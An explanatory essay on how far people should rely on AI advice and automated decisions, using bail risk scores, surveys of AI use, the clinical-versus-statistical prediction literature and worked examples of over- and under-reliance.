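# How far people should rely on AI advice and automated decisions

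## What it means to rely on an automated adviser

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant will await trial in jail or at home. In many American courts the judge also sees a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. If the score is given as "high risk", the judge, who signs the order in every case, may detain the defendant because of it, release him despite it, or have made up her mind before seeing it.

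The risk score is an automated adviser, meaning a system that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or answer but leaves the final decision to them. Other examples are software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray for a radiologist, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT when someone asks it whether to see a doctor about a rash. Psychologists, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have asked how much weight such advice deserves. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what makes a decision good, and some of the confusion arises because they use the same few words in different senses.

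### Advice, decisions, reliance and trust

Advice differs from an automated decision in that a person can still reject it. If the court's computer sent every "high risk" defendant straight to jail, the computer would be making the decision instead of the judge. In practice the difference can be small. A judge who has only a few minutes for each case and always follows the label is still the legal decision-maker, but the same people would go to jail without her. The public does seem to care about the distinction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which Americans were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using AI themselves.

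Reliance means acting on a system's output, which is behaviour that an observer can count. Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, roughly the expectation that it will help when the outcome is uncertain, and philosophers dispute whether a machine can properly be trusted. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI and warn against inferring either one from the other. A person may have to use a system they think little of. What people say about their own reliance can also mislead. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so, yet the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not respond that way to such an alert.

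More Americans use AI for financial guidance than have a great deal of confidence in it. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp's report on a Gallup study, says that about three-quarters of Americans sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those seekers used AI tools, which comes to 13 or 14% of all adults. Only 3% of adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money, so even if all of them used it, most users would still lack that level of confidence. Those users do not necessarily distrust AI outright, since up to three in ten adults have at least some confidence in it.

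### How reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice when one's own judgement, or a feasible check, would have been right. For example, a judge reads a defendant's file and leans towards release, but detains him because the system labels him "high risk", when he would have returned for his trial. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice in favour of one's own wrong judgement. The judge under-relies if she releases a young man labelled "high risk" because he seems polite, and he then doesn't return for his trial.

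Both words describe errors in particular cases. Two other terms describe tendencies that can cause such errors. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over available, correct information that contradicts it. For example, a judge who sees a "high risk" label may pass over a note in the file saying that the defendant missed his last court date because he was in hospital. A "low risk" label may also lead her to stop reading before she reaches a recent threat against a witness. Researchers call it an error of commission when a person follows a bad instruction, and an error of omission when a person misses a problem that the system failed to flag.

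Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. For example, a judge who dismisses a risk score shows algorithm aversion only if they would have deferred to a probation officer with the same opinion.

A judge should have discrimination, the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. (Unequal treatment of groups, another meaning of the word, is usually called bias.) Discrimination differs from caution. A judge who ignores every label can never over-rely, and one who follows every label can never under-rely, but neither is telling good labels from bad ones. Telling judges to be more sceptical will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance unless they become sceptical mainly of the incorrect labels.

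### A hundred cases

A made-up example helps show where these errors occur. In each of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person forms an answer, sees the tool's answer, and then makes a final decision.

| Whose answer is right | Cases | If the person follows the tool | If the person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Right | Right |
| Only the tool's | 20 | Right | Wrong (under-reliance) |
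| Only the person's | 10 | Wrong (over-reliance) | Right |
| Neither | 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Total right** | | **80** | **70** |

The tool alone scores 80 and the person alone scores 70. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the tool or the person had it would score 90.

The 10 cases in which neither is right are hard to classify. Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the tool have given the same wrong one, so no disagreement warns the person to look again. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers count such cases differently. On what they call the traditional view, anyone who ends up with the tool's wrong answer has over-relied, whatever they thought beforehand. A newer approach, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves these cases out because it measures only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. Under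 the definition given above, following the tool here counts as over-reliance only if a feasible check, such as a phone call to the defendant's employer, would have exposed the mistake. Where such checks exist, a careful person can get more than 90 cases right, since 90 is the limit only for someone choosing between their own first answer and the tool's.

Leaving such checks aside, the score depends on the 30 disagreements. Let *a* be the share of right advice that the person accepts in the 20 cases where only the tool is right, and *w* the share of wrong advice that the person accepts in the 10 cases where only the person is right. If the person leaves alone the cases where the two agree, then:

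score = 60 + 20*a* + 10(1 − *w*)

Accepting all the advice gives a score of 80, accepting none gives 70, and tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 75 on average. Discrimination means that *a* is larger than *w*, but a judge who discriminates can still score lower than the tool alone. If she accepts 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, she scores 60 + 14 + 5 = 79, compared with the tool's 80. If she accepts 90% of the right advice and still 50% of the wrong, she scores 83.

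An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. In these terms, the same condition is that the judge beats the tool only if more than half of the overrides are right. Overrides made at random would be right only a third of the time, because the tool is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements.

The table also shows why agreement is a poor measure of reliance. A judge who ignores the label will still agree with it in 70 cases out of 100, the 60 where both are right and the 10 where both are wrong. So judges in a court may decide as the tool recommends 70% of the time without relying on it at all. Most experimenters therefore have people commit to an answer before they see the advice, then compare it with their final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies. The comparison isn't possible when a judge receives the label and the file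 together, because there is no first answer.

Courts pose a further difficulty because, unlike in a laboratory task, the right answer is not always known. A defendant held in jail cannot miss his court date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released, and the records do not distinguish a wrongful detention from a necessary one.

A person who always follows the tool makes ten errors of over-reliance and still does better than she would on her own. Her reliance is excessive if she could pick out even a few of the tool's mistakes without rejecting much good advice. Otherwise, she would get fewer answers right by relying on it less.

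### How many people take advice from AI

Far more people use AI than use it for advice. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they ever use an AI chatbot, up from 33% in August 2024, when the question was slightly different. Other pollsters get higher numbers with broader questions, which can include people who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up. NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) reports an August 2026 poll by NPR and Ipsos in which 61% had used an AI tool for any purpose, and Rutgers found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool.

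*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted for Pew in February, is the best source on what people use chatbots for. It found that 42% of adults use them to search for information. Far fewer use them for medical advice (20%), diet and fitness information (20%), or emotional support or advice (10%). These uses overlap, since someone who searches for whether two medicines can be taken together is in effect asking for medical advice.

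The most detailed figures are on health. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June about eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% gave at least one. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The 15% figure matters most for the question of reliance, because the chatbot's answer directly informs what the person does next. Nearly all of these health users call the information at least somewhat helpful, but this isn't evidence that the information is right, because a person who accepts a wrong answer and never finds out will also call it helpful.

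Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers the 27% of internet-using US adults who turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including those who only want entertainment. In this group, 67% have consulted AI on health, fitness or lifestyle choices (roughly 18% of all internet-using adults), 41% on major financial questions (11%), 39% on career or education (11%), 31% on major family issues (8%) and 11% on how to vote (3%). The true shares of all internet-using adults are probably higher, because the pollsters asked only this group. In the NPR poll, 6% of Americans use AI for spiritual guidance.

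Hardly any of these questions measure reliance, since a person can ask a chatbot something and then ignore the reply. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) comes closer. It reports that about one in four adults had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere, as had 58% of people who use AI several times a day. In the same poll, 28% of adults had used a chatbot in a single week for information about a symptom or medication, and 21% each for money or taxes and for legal questions.

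These numbers call for some caution. They come from a press release about an online sample, issued for a gala whose sponsors included AI companies, and the weekly medical figure is higher than the share of adults who told Pew that they *ever* use chatbots for medical advice. Even if the numbers are accurate, they don't measure over-reliance, because acting on an answer without checking it is over-reliance only when the answer is wrong and the person's own judgement or a feasible check would have been right.

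Human professionals remain a more common source of health information than AI. PBS reports that in a February poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, about eight in ten adults had gone to a doctor or other professional for health information in the past year, while about three in ten had gone to AI.

### Where the positions divide

There are four competing views on how people should treat this advice. The first is that people should almost always follow a tool that has a better record than they do, and accept its mistakes because they would make more. The second is that no fixed level of reliance is right, and that people should learn where a tool tends to fail and decide case by case how much to rely on it. The third is that a machine's record can justify relying on it, but that people should trust only those who can make a commitment and answer for breaking it. The fourth is that some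 decisions, especially those that could take away someone's liberty, must be left to a person however well the tool performs.

The first two disagree largely about whether people can spot bad advice. If they can, the judge in the table could gain some of the ten points between 80 and 90; otherwise she does best to take the 80. Whether the ability lasts also matters. The judge scored 70 alone because she had practice at deciding alone, and after some years of following labels she may no longer be able to do so, or to recognise the ten cases where she was right and the tool was wrong.

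The other two positions depend more on whether accuracy is all that matters, and the table measures only accuracy. A defendant who goes to jail may also want to know the reason, and to have someone to hold responsible if the reason was bad. People who think he is owed those things will not accept higher accuracy as a substitute.

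## The case for following the better predictor

According to the first position, a judge should follow a risk score even when she feels sure it is wrong, if she knows it has predicted missed court dates better than she has. The evidence for this view comes from decades of comparisons between experts and formulas, and most of those formulas were far simpler than today's AI.

### Formulas against experts

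In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the facts and forms a judgement in their head. In statistical prediction, the facts are combined by a formula based on what happened to similar people in the past. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with making the choice between them a central question in applied psychology.

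The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age, offence and whether they had ever held a job. Burgess gave each man one point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. In 1928 he compared his method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men who had come before the parole board.

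| Who predicted | Right when predicting success on parole | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points clearly beat each psychiatrist in one column and roughly tied in the other. They also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Still, about half of the men the points marked as likely violators did not violate parole. The argument for following a formula requires only that it predict better than the alternative, even if it predicts poorly.

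Meehl had about 20 such comparisons by 1954, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. By the time Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) wrote *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, there were nearly 100, with the same result in virtually every one. ("Actuarial" here means statistical.) Their later chapter, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), returned to parole, this time in Pennsylvania.

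*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), the best-known count, is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was substantially more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were substantially more accurate in 8. On average the formula was about 10% more accurate. The experts did about as well or better in just over half of the studies, so the usual summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong. But a person who had to choose either the formula or the experts for all 136 studies would choose the formula. Recht also cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the formula and 10% favoured the expert.

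Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, draw a "Golden Rule" from this record: given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts, and typically more reliably. They also describe a formula that predicted the auction price of mature red Bordeaux better than expert wine tasters did. The wine trade reacted badly to the formula, which accounted for 83% of the variation in price.

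### Why a simple formula can win

A formula weighs the same facts the same way every time, while an expert may weigh them differently when tired, after a shocking case, or because the worst fact happened to be on the first page. If those changes have nothing to do with the person being judged, they only add errors.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 30 of them will miss court. A formula that predicts that all 100 will appear is right 70 times. A judge who knows that 30 will miss court may try to pick them out. If she has only the files to go on, she will on average catch 9 of the 30 and wrongly pick 21 others, so she will be right 58 times, 12 fewer than the formula.

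Recht gives a general proof of this. Sort people into groups whose recorded data are the same, and let *q* be the share of a group to whom the outcome happens. If S(*p*, 1) is the penalty for predicting *p* when it happens and S(*p*, 0) the penalty when it doesn't, then the average penalty in that group is:

*q*S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*)S(*p*, 0)

The best *p* depends only on *q* and on the penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, for example, the best prediction for everyone in the group is *q*. Recht calls the contest "rigged" because once people agree to score predictions by their average, a rule built from averages is bound to do well. In practice, though, a formula has to estimate *q* from past cases and can get it wrong, and an expert may notice things that nobody recorded. The studies are still useful because they can show which of these matters more, which the proof cannot do.

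Experts are still needed to gather the facts. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study in which doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated a list of features, and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the features did, so the doctors had identified useful information but combined it badly.

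Meehl limited his claim to cases where the expert and the formula have the same data and the question has a short list of possible answers, such as whether a defendant will miss court. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. The record therefore supports deferring to risk scores much better than it supports deferring to a chatbot on whether to leave a husband, since nobody has tallied how often a chatbot's answers to that question were right. However, the range of usable data has grown since 1954. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed medical records, which no formula of Meehl's day could use.

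### Replacing one's own reasons

Once people know that another source is better, they still have to decide what to do with their own opinion. Two philosophers have argued against the obvious answer, which is to give the better source more weight but still give some weight to one's own opinion.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued roughly that A has authority over B if B would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to him by following A's directives than by weighing those reasons himself. The directive then pre-empts B's reasons, meaning it takes their place. Suppose a mountain guide orders a climber to turn back. The climber shouldn't weigh the order against the clear sky, because the guide has already taken the sky into account, and counting it again would undo the benefit of having a guide.

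Linda Zagzebski extended this from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against it, rather than being added to them. This holds whatever the authority believes, so a judge who accepts "high risk" from a source must be equally ready to accept "low risk" from it. A person is justified in deferring this way when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to form beliefs that survive their own reflection by believing the authority than by working the matter out themselves. Zagzebski allows that even instruments such as thermometers and GPS systems can have this kind of authority.

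Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the usual defence of pre-emption, the track-record argument. If an authority reliably outperforms someone, any half-measure between its view and theirs risks making them less accurate. The made-up 100 cases from the previous section show how much a half-measure can cost. There, the person and the tool were both right in 60 cases, only the tool in 20 and only the person in 10. Suppose the person yields to the tool in a share *r* of disagreements and cannot tell its good advice from its bad, so that *r* is the same in the 20 cases as in the 10. Then:

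score = 60 + 20*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 70 + 10*r*

The score rises in a straight line from 70, when the person never yields, to 80, when they always do. A judge whose tool is right in two-thirds of their disagreements therefore does best by yielding every time, just as someone betting on a coin that lands heads two times in three does best by always betting on heads. If she yielded only two-thirds of the time because that seemed fair, she would score about 76.7.

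The equation assumes that the judge yields at random, but a judge who weighs reasons carefully will often reach the same conclusion. When she and the tool disagree, the tool is right twice as often as she is, so a fact in the file justifies an override only if it is more than twice as common in the cases where she is right as in the cases where the tool is right. If she is right in 10 cases and the tool in 20, and half of the defendants in each group seem polite, then overriding the tool for politeness fixes 5 errors and creates 10. Weighing the tool's advice alongside her own reasons therefore leads to a different decision than simply following the tool only when she has a reason strong enough to beat those odds.

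### Whether a machine can be an authority

Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they can be much better placed than their users to find the truth in a narrow field. Some object that an authority must have beliefs and intend to communicate them. Lange replies that machines already seem to fill the role, which counts against requiring beliefs.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), deny that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, and they reject the inference from a system's high accuracy to an obligation to rely on it. They hold that expertise requires understanding, which an accurate system can lack. This is a good reason not to call a risk score an expert, but a weaker reason for a judge to ignore one. A nurse should trust a thermometer over the back of her hand, even though the thermometer has no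 understanding of fever. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on whether AI systems can give testimony, expresses doubt that revising such concepts to fit AI does much to settle the important questions. That seems right here, because the equation above works the same way whatever one calls the tool.

The more damaging objections are to pre-emption itself. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and argues that replacing all of one's previous reasons causes problems. Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should not have a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own with them. Lange thinks that AI makes the standard objections more serious. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a human specialist's can usually get some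 account of the specialist's reasons, but a doctor who drops it in favour of an opaque system's verdict may be left with no reasons at all. And because the system is so often right, she may assume that it has already considered whatever is bothering her.

Lange therefore rejects pre-emption for AI, but his alternative keeps much of it. He argues that users should defer unless the question falls outside the system's tested field, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account. He adds that few current systems would easily meet the standard for deferring to them at all.

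### Giving up on a tool after it errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people often do the reverse of what the track-record argument recommends. In the first of their five experiments, participants used facts from application files to forecast how well MBA students had done, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Each participant first saw how the model had performed, how they had performed themselves, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later forecasts or on their own.

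About two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had, although it was the better forecaster. Even people who had watched the model outperform them were less likely to choose it. Wounded pride can't fully explain this, because the researchers found the same pattern when the alternative was another person's forecasts.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since anyone who expected a nearly perfect model learned something from its mistakes. But those mistakes matter only in comparison with the alternative's, and the participants who saw both sets of forecasts could compare the two. In the 100 cases, a judge who gives up on the tool after a few of its 20 errors goes back to making 30 of her own. The experiment forced an all-or-nothing choice, though, so it doesn't show what participants would have done if they could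 have accepted some forecasts and rejected others.

### The broken leg

The best-known objection to always following the formula comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance close to zero, while the table still gives 90% because it doesn't account for injuries. A similar case in court might be a man whose score is "high risk" because he missed three court dates, all while he was in another county's jail.

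Both sides agree that the professor with the broken leg won't go to the movies. Even a defender of pre-emption can say that the table has no authority that Friday, because someone who knows about the leg no longer has any reason to think the table is the better predictor. The two sides disagree about how often people who think they have found such an exception are right. Meehl proposed checking how often a clinician has been right when calling a case different, and ignoring the clinician if the table still has the better record in those cases.

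Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make too many exceptions and so introduce more errors than they correct. In one study they describe, a formula based on intelligence tests correctly identified progressive brain disease in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians with the same test results managed 58%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answers, they got 75% right, which was still 8 points below what they would have scored by copying those answers.

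The same thing can happen to the judge in the 100 cases. If she follows the tool except for three genuine broken legs, she scores 83. If she also overrides it in five cases that only look like broken legs, she scores 78, which is worse than if she had never looked for any. Dawes and his co-authors did suggest that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but nobody had properly tested this at the time.

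A judge can keep overrides rare by overriding only for a fact that the formula did not have. The dates in the other county's jail are such a fact. A feeling that the man's record looks worse than it is would not justify an override, because the formula has already counted the record. The judge can apply this rule only if she knows what went into the score, and she may not know that if the system is opaque.

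### When the record misleads

A predictor's past accuracy may not last, because people change. Recht reports that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy unless someone keeps updating them. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, but medical risk assessments can go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. A court that starts texting reminders to defendants could make its own risk score out of date, because people who used to forget their hearings would now turn up.

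If the tool gets bad enough, the advice to yield reverses. Suppose a new count finds that the tool is right in only 12 of the 30 disagreements and the judge in 18. Her score is now 78 − 6*r*, and she does best never to yield. This is still following the better predictor, which is now the judge. But someone has to keep counting, and if the judge has stopped forming her own opinions, there is nothing to compare the tool's with. The judge can become less accurate too, since her experience also comes from the past.

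A tool that predicts the wrong thing is harder to catch. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined software that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The software could have had this flaw even if it predicted cost very accurately.

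Risk scores have a similar weakness, because courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only who was arrested. Suppose two men are equally likely to steal, but police patrol one man's street far more heavily. A score trained on arrests will be higher for the man on that street, and later arrest records will seem to confirm it. A judge who rates the two men equally will look like the worse predictor, and more arrest records will not correct the mistake.

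## The case for deciding how far to rely in each case

A tool that is right in 80% of cases overall may be right in 95% of cases of one kind and 60% of another. According to the second position, people should therefore rely on it more in the cases where it is more reliable. Engineers developed much of this view while studying autopilots and factory controls, well before people could get advice from chatbots.

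### Matching trust to the machine

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases where people trusted automation too much and cases where they trusted it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Advice to trust machines less might have saved the ship, but it would have made things worse in the mills. Lee and See therefore tell designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust.

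They call trust calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. If a judge thinks a risk score is right 80% of the time, and it is, her trust is well calibrated. Resolution is their word for how finely trust follows differences in the machine's capability. The judge's trust may still have poor resolution if she trusts the score equally for every defendant. Trust has specificity when it attaches to one function or one moment instead of to the whole system. For example, a judge might rely more on a system's score for missed court dates than on its score for violence, and rely less on both in the months after the county changes its bail rules.

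Resolution can be worth a lot. In the 100 made-up cases from the earlier sections, the tool alone scores 80 and the person alone scores 70. Suppose half of the defendants have lived in the county for years, and the other half are newcomers with little in the local records.

| Defendants | Cases | Tool right | Judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term residents | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Newcomers | 50 | 35 | 40 |
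| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **70** |

A judge who follows the tool for residents and her own opinion for newcomers scores 85. She only needs to know which group of defendants the tool handles badly, not which individual labels are wrong.

A defender of the first position could accept this policy, since the judge is following the better predictor in each group. The two positions disagree about what she should do when she thinks the tool is wrong about a particular resident. The second position allows her to override the tool if she is good enough at recognising when it is wrong.

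### How good is good enough

According to Raees and Papangelis, Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Acting on it matters because a judge might suspect that a label is wrong and still follow it to avoid writing an explanation.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two proportions that Schemmer and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the tool's answer when they were wrong at first and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the tool was wrong. On this account, reliance counts as appropriate only if the person and the tool together do better than either would alone.

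Both proportions are already in the formula for the 100 cases, where relative AI reliance is *a* and relative self-reliance is 1 − *w*. The score can be rearranged:

60 + 20*a* + 10(1 − *w*) = 70 + 10(2*a* − *w*)

This beats the tool's 80 only if:

2*a* − *w* > 1

For the judge who scored 83 by accepting 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong, 2*a* − *w* is 1.3. For a judge who accepts 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong, it is exactly 1, so she scores 80. She can clearly tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but she scores the same as someone who accepts every label.

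The 2 in the condition is there because the tool is right in twice as many disagreements as the person. More generally, let *T* be the number of cases in which only the tool is right and *P* the number in which only the person is right. The person improves on the tool if:

*P*(1 − *w*) > *T*(1 − *a*)

The left side is the number of good overrides and the right side is the number of bad ones. A better tool makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the court buys a new tool that is right in 27 of the 30 disagreements, and the judge is right in the other 3. If she still accepts 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, she averages 1.5 good overrides and 2.7 bad ones. With the same skill that gained her three points with the old tool, she now loses about one.

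The condition also shows why a safeguard should not be judged only by how much over-reliance it prevents. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some interventions reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the original 100 cases, a warning that lowers *w* from 0.5 to 0.3 saves two cases, but if it also lowers *a* from 0.9 to 0.8, it loses two others. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance, although 10 used relative AI reliance, which captures much the same thing as under-reliance.

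Asking people how much they rely on an AI system is a poor substitute for counting how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the system more tended to follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

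How often someone follows a tool is a poor measure of how well they use it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it in seven. The person gets all ten right if the three overrides all fall on the AI's mistakes, but only four if they all fall on correct recommendations.

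Counting errors can even lead to the wrong conclusion about whether someone relies on a tool too much or too little. The judge in the earlier example scored 79 by accepting 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. The traditional count includes the 10 cases where she and the tool are both wrong, so she accepts wrong advice 15 times and rejects right advice 6 times. By that count she seems to rely on the tool too much, but she would have scored 80 if she had followed it every time.

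Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed the same contradiction in published experiments. They resolve it by comparing the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the tool's. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the tool. The appropriate level is the share in which the rational decision-maker would do so.

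They then split the person's losses in two. They calculate the score the rational decision-maker would get by following the tool exactly as often as the person does, but in the best cases for it. The gap between this score and the best possible score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. The gap between this score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the tool in the wrong cases.

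Here is the same analysis for the 100 cases, assuming the files contain enough clues for a perfect reader to score 90. (Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the difference between that best score and the better of the person's and the tool's scores alone.)

| How the judge treats advice | Follows the tool, out of 30 disagreements | Best score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
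|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% of right, 50% of wrong | 19 | 89 | 79 | 1 | 10 |
| Accepts 90% of right, 50% of wrong | 23 | 87 | 83 | 3 | 4 |
| Accepts everything | 30 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

The ideal is to follow the tool in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The first judge follows it in 19, so telling her to rely on it more or less would hardly help unless she also learned to pick her cases better. The judge who accepts everything follows it in all 30, which is 10 too many, but she has no discrimination loss because she doesn't try to tell the cases apart.

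If the files contained no clues to when the tool was wrong, even a perfectly rational judge would follow it every time and score 80. The appropriate level of reliance would then be 100%, and the two positions would lead to the same advice.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to improve results because they led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even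 a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's answer from the start.

The method also distinguishes a sensible decision that turns out badly from a careless one. Guo and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which separates grading reliance by its outcome from grading it by its strategy. If a tool is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of case and the judge is right six times in ten, she should follow the tool on those cases unless she has further evidence. She will sometimes over-rely by following it when it is wrong, but she shouldn't change her strategy each time that happens.

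### Blending two estimates

A judge has to choose between release and detention, but someone estimating a number can choose a value between their own estimate and the tool's. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work, though statisticians have a standard formula for combining two estimates.

Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $300,000 and a pricing tool estimates $330,000. The buyer and the tool are both unbiased, meaning their errors average zero over many houses. The buyer's errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of $20,000, and the tool's of $10,000. The errors are also independent, so knowing that the buyer guessed too high doesn't help predict whether the tool did too.

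If the tool's estimate gets weight *k* and the buyer's gets 1 − *k*, the best *k* is the buyer's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, *k* is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, which gives a blended estimate of $324,000. The blend's squared error is 0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 = 80, so the standard deviation of its error is about $8,900. That is lower than the tool's $10,000, even though the buyer's errors are typically twice as large as the tool's.

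The track-record argument for replacing one's own opinion with a better source's therefore doesn't carry over to numbers. On a yes-or-no question, someone who can't tell good advice from bad does worse by following the better source only some of the time than by always following it. With a number, combining the two estimates lets independent errors partly cancel out, but the weights have to be right. If the buyer splits the difference, the error rises to about $11,200, which is worse than using the tool alone. In this example, the buyer improves on the tool only by giving it more than 60% of the weight.

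The errors may not be independent. The buyer and the tool may both have looked at the same recent sales, one of which was unusually high because two bidders both wanted to live next to their parents. Let σₚ be the standard deviation of the person's errors, σₜ that of the tool's, and ρ the correlation between them, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always rise and fall together. (It can also be negative.) The weight that makes the blend's squared error smallest is:

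*k* = (σₚ² − ρσₚσₜ) / (σₚ² + σₜ² − 2ρσₚσₜ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the tool's weight is (400 − 100)/(500 − 200) = 1, so the buyer's estimate adds nothing. In general, this happens when ρ equals σₜ/σₚ, so the less accurate a person is compared with the tool, the less correlated their errors must be with the tool's for their estimate to help.

How much a person should defer therefore depends on what information they have that the tool lacks, as well as on which of them has the better record. If the buyer has only read the listing, her errors will probably resemble the tool's. If she has visited the house and smelled damp in the basement, she has information the tool lacks. The damp is a milder version of Professor Glotz's broken leg, so she should adjust the tool's estimate rather than discard it.

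### When a check is worth it

A person can also look for more evidence before deciding. This takes time and money, and nobody can check everything. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that the check will reveal this if so, and *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice. If the check never casts doubt on good advice, it is worth doing when:

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

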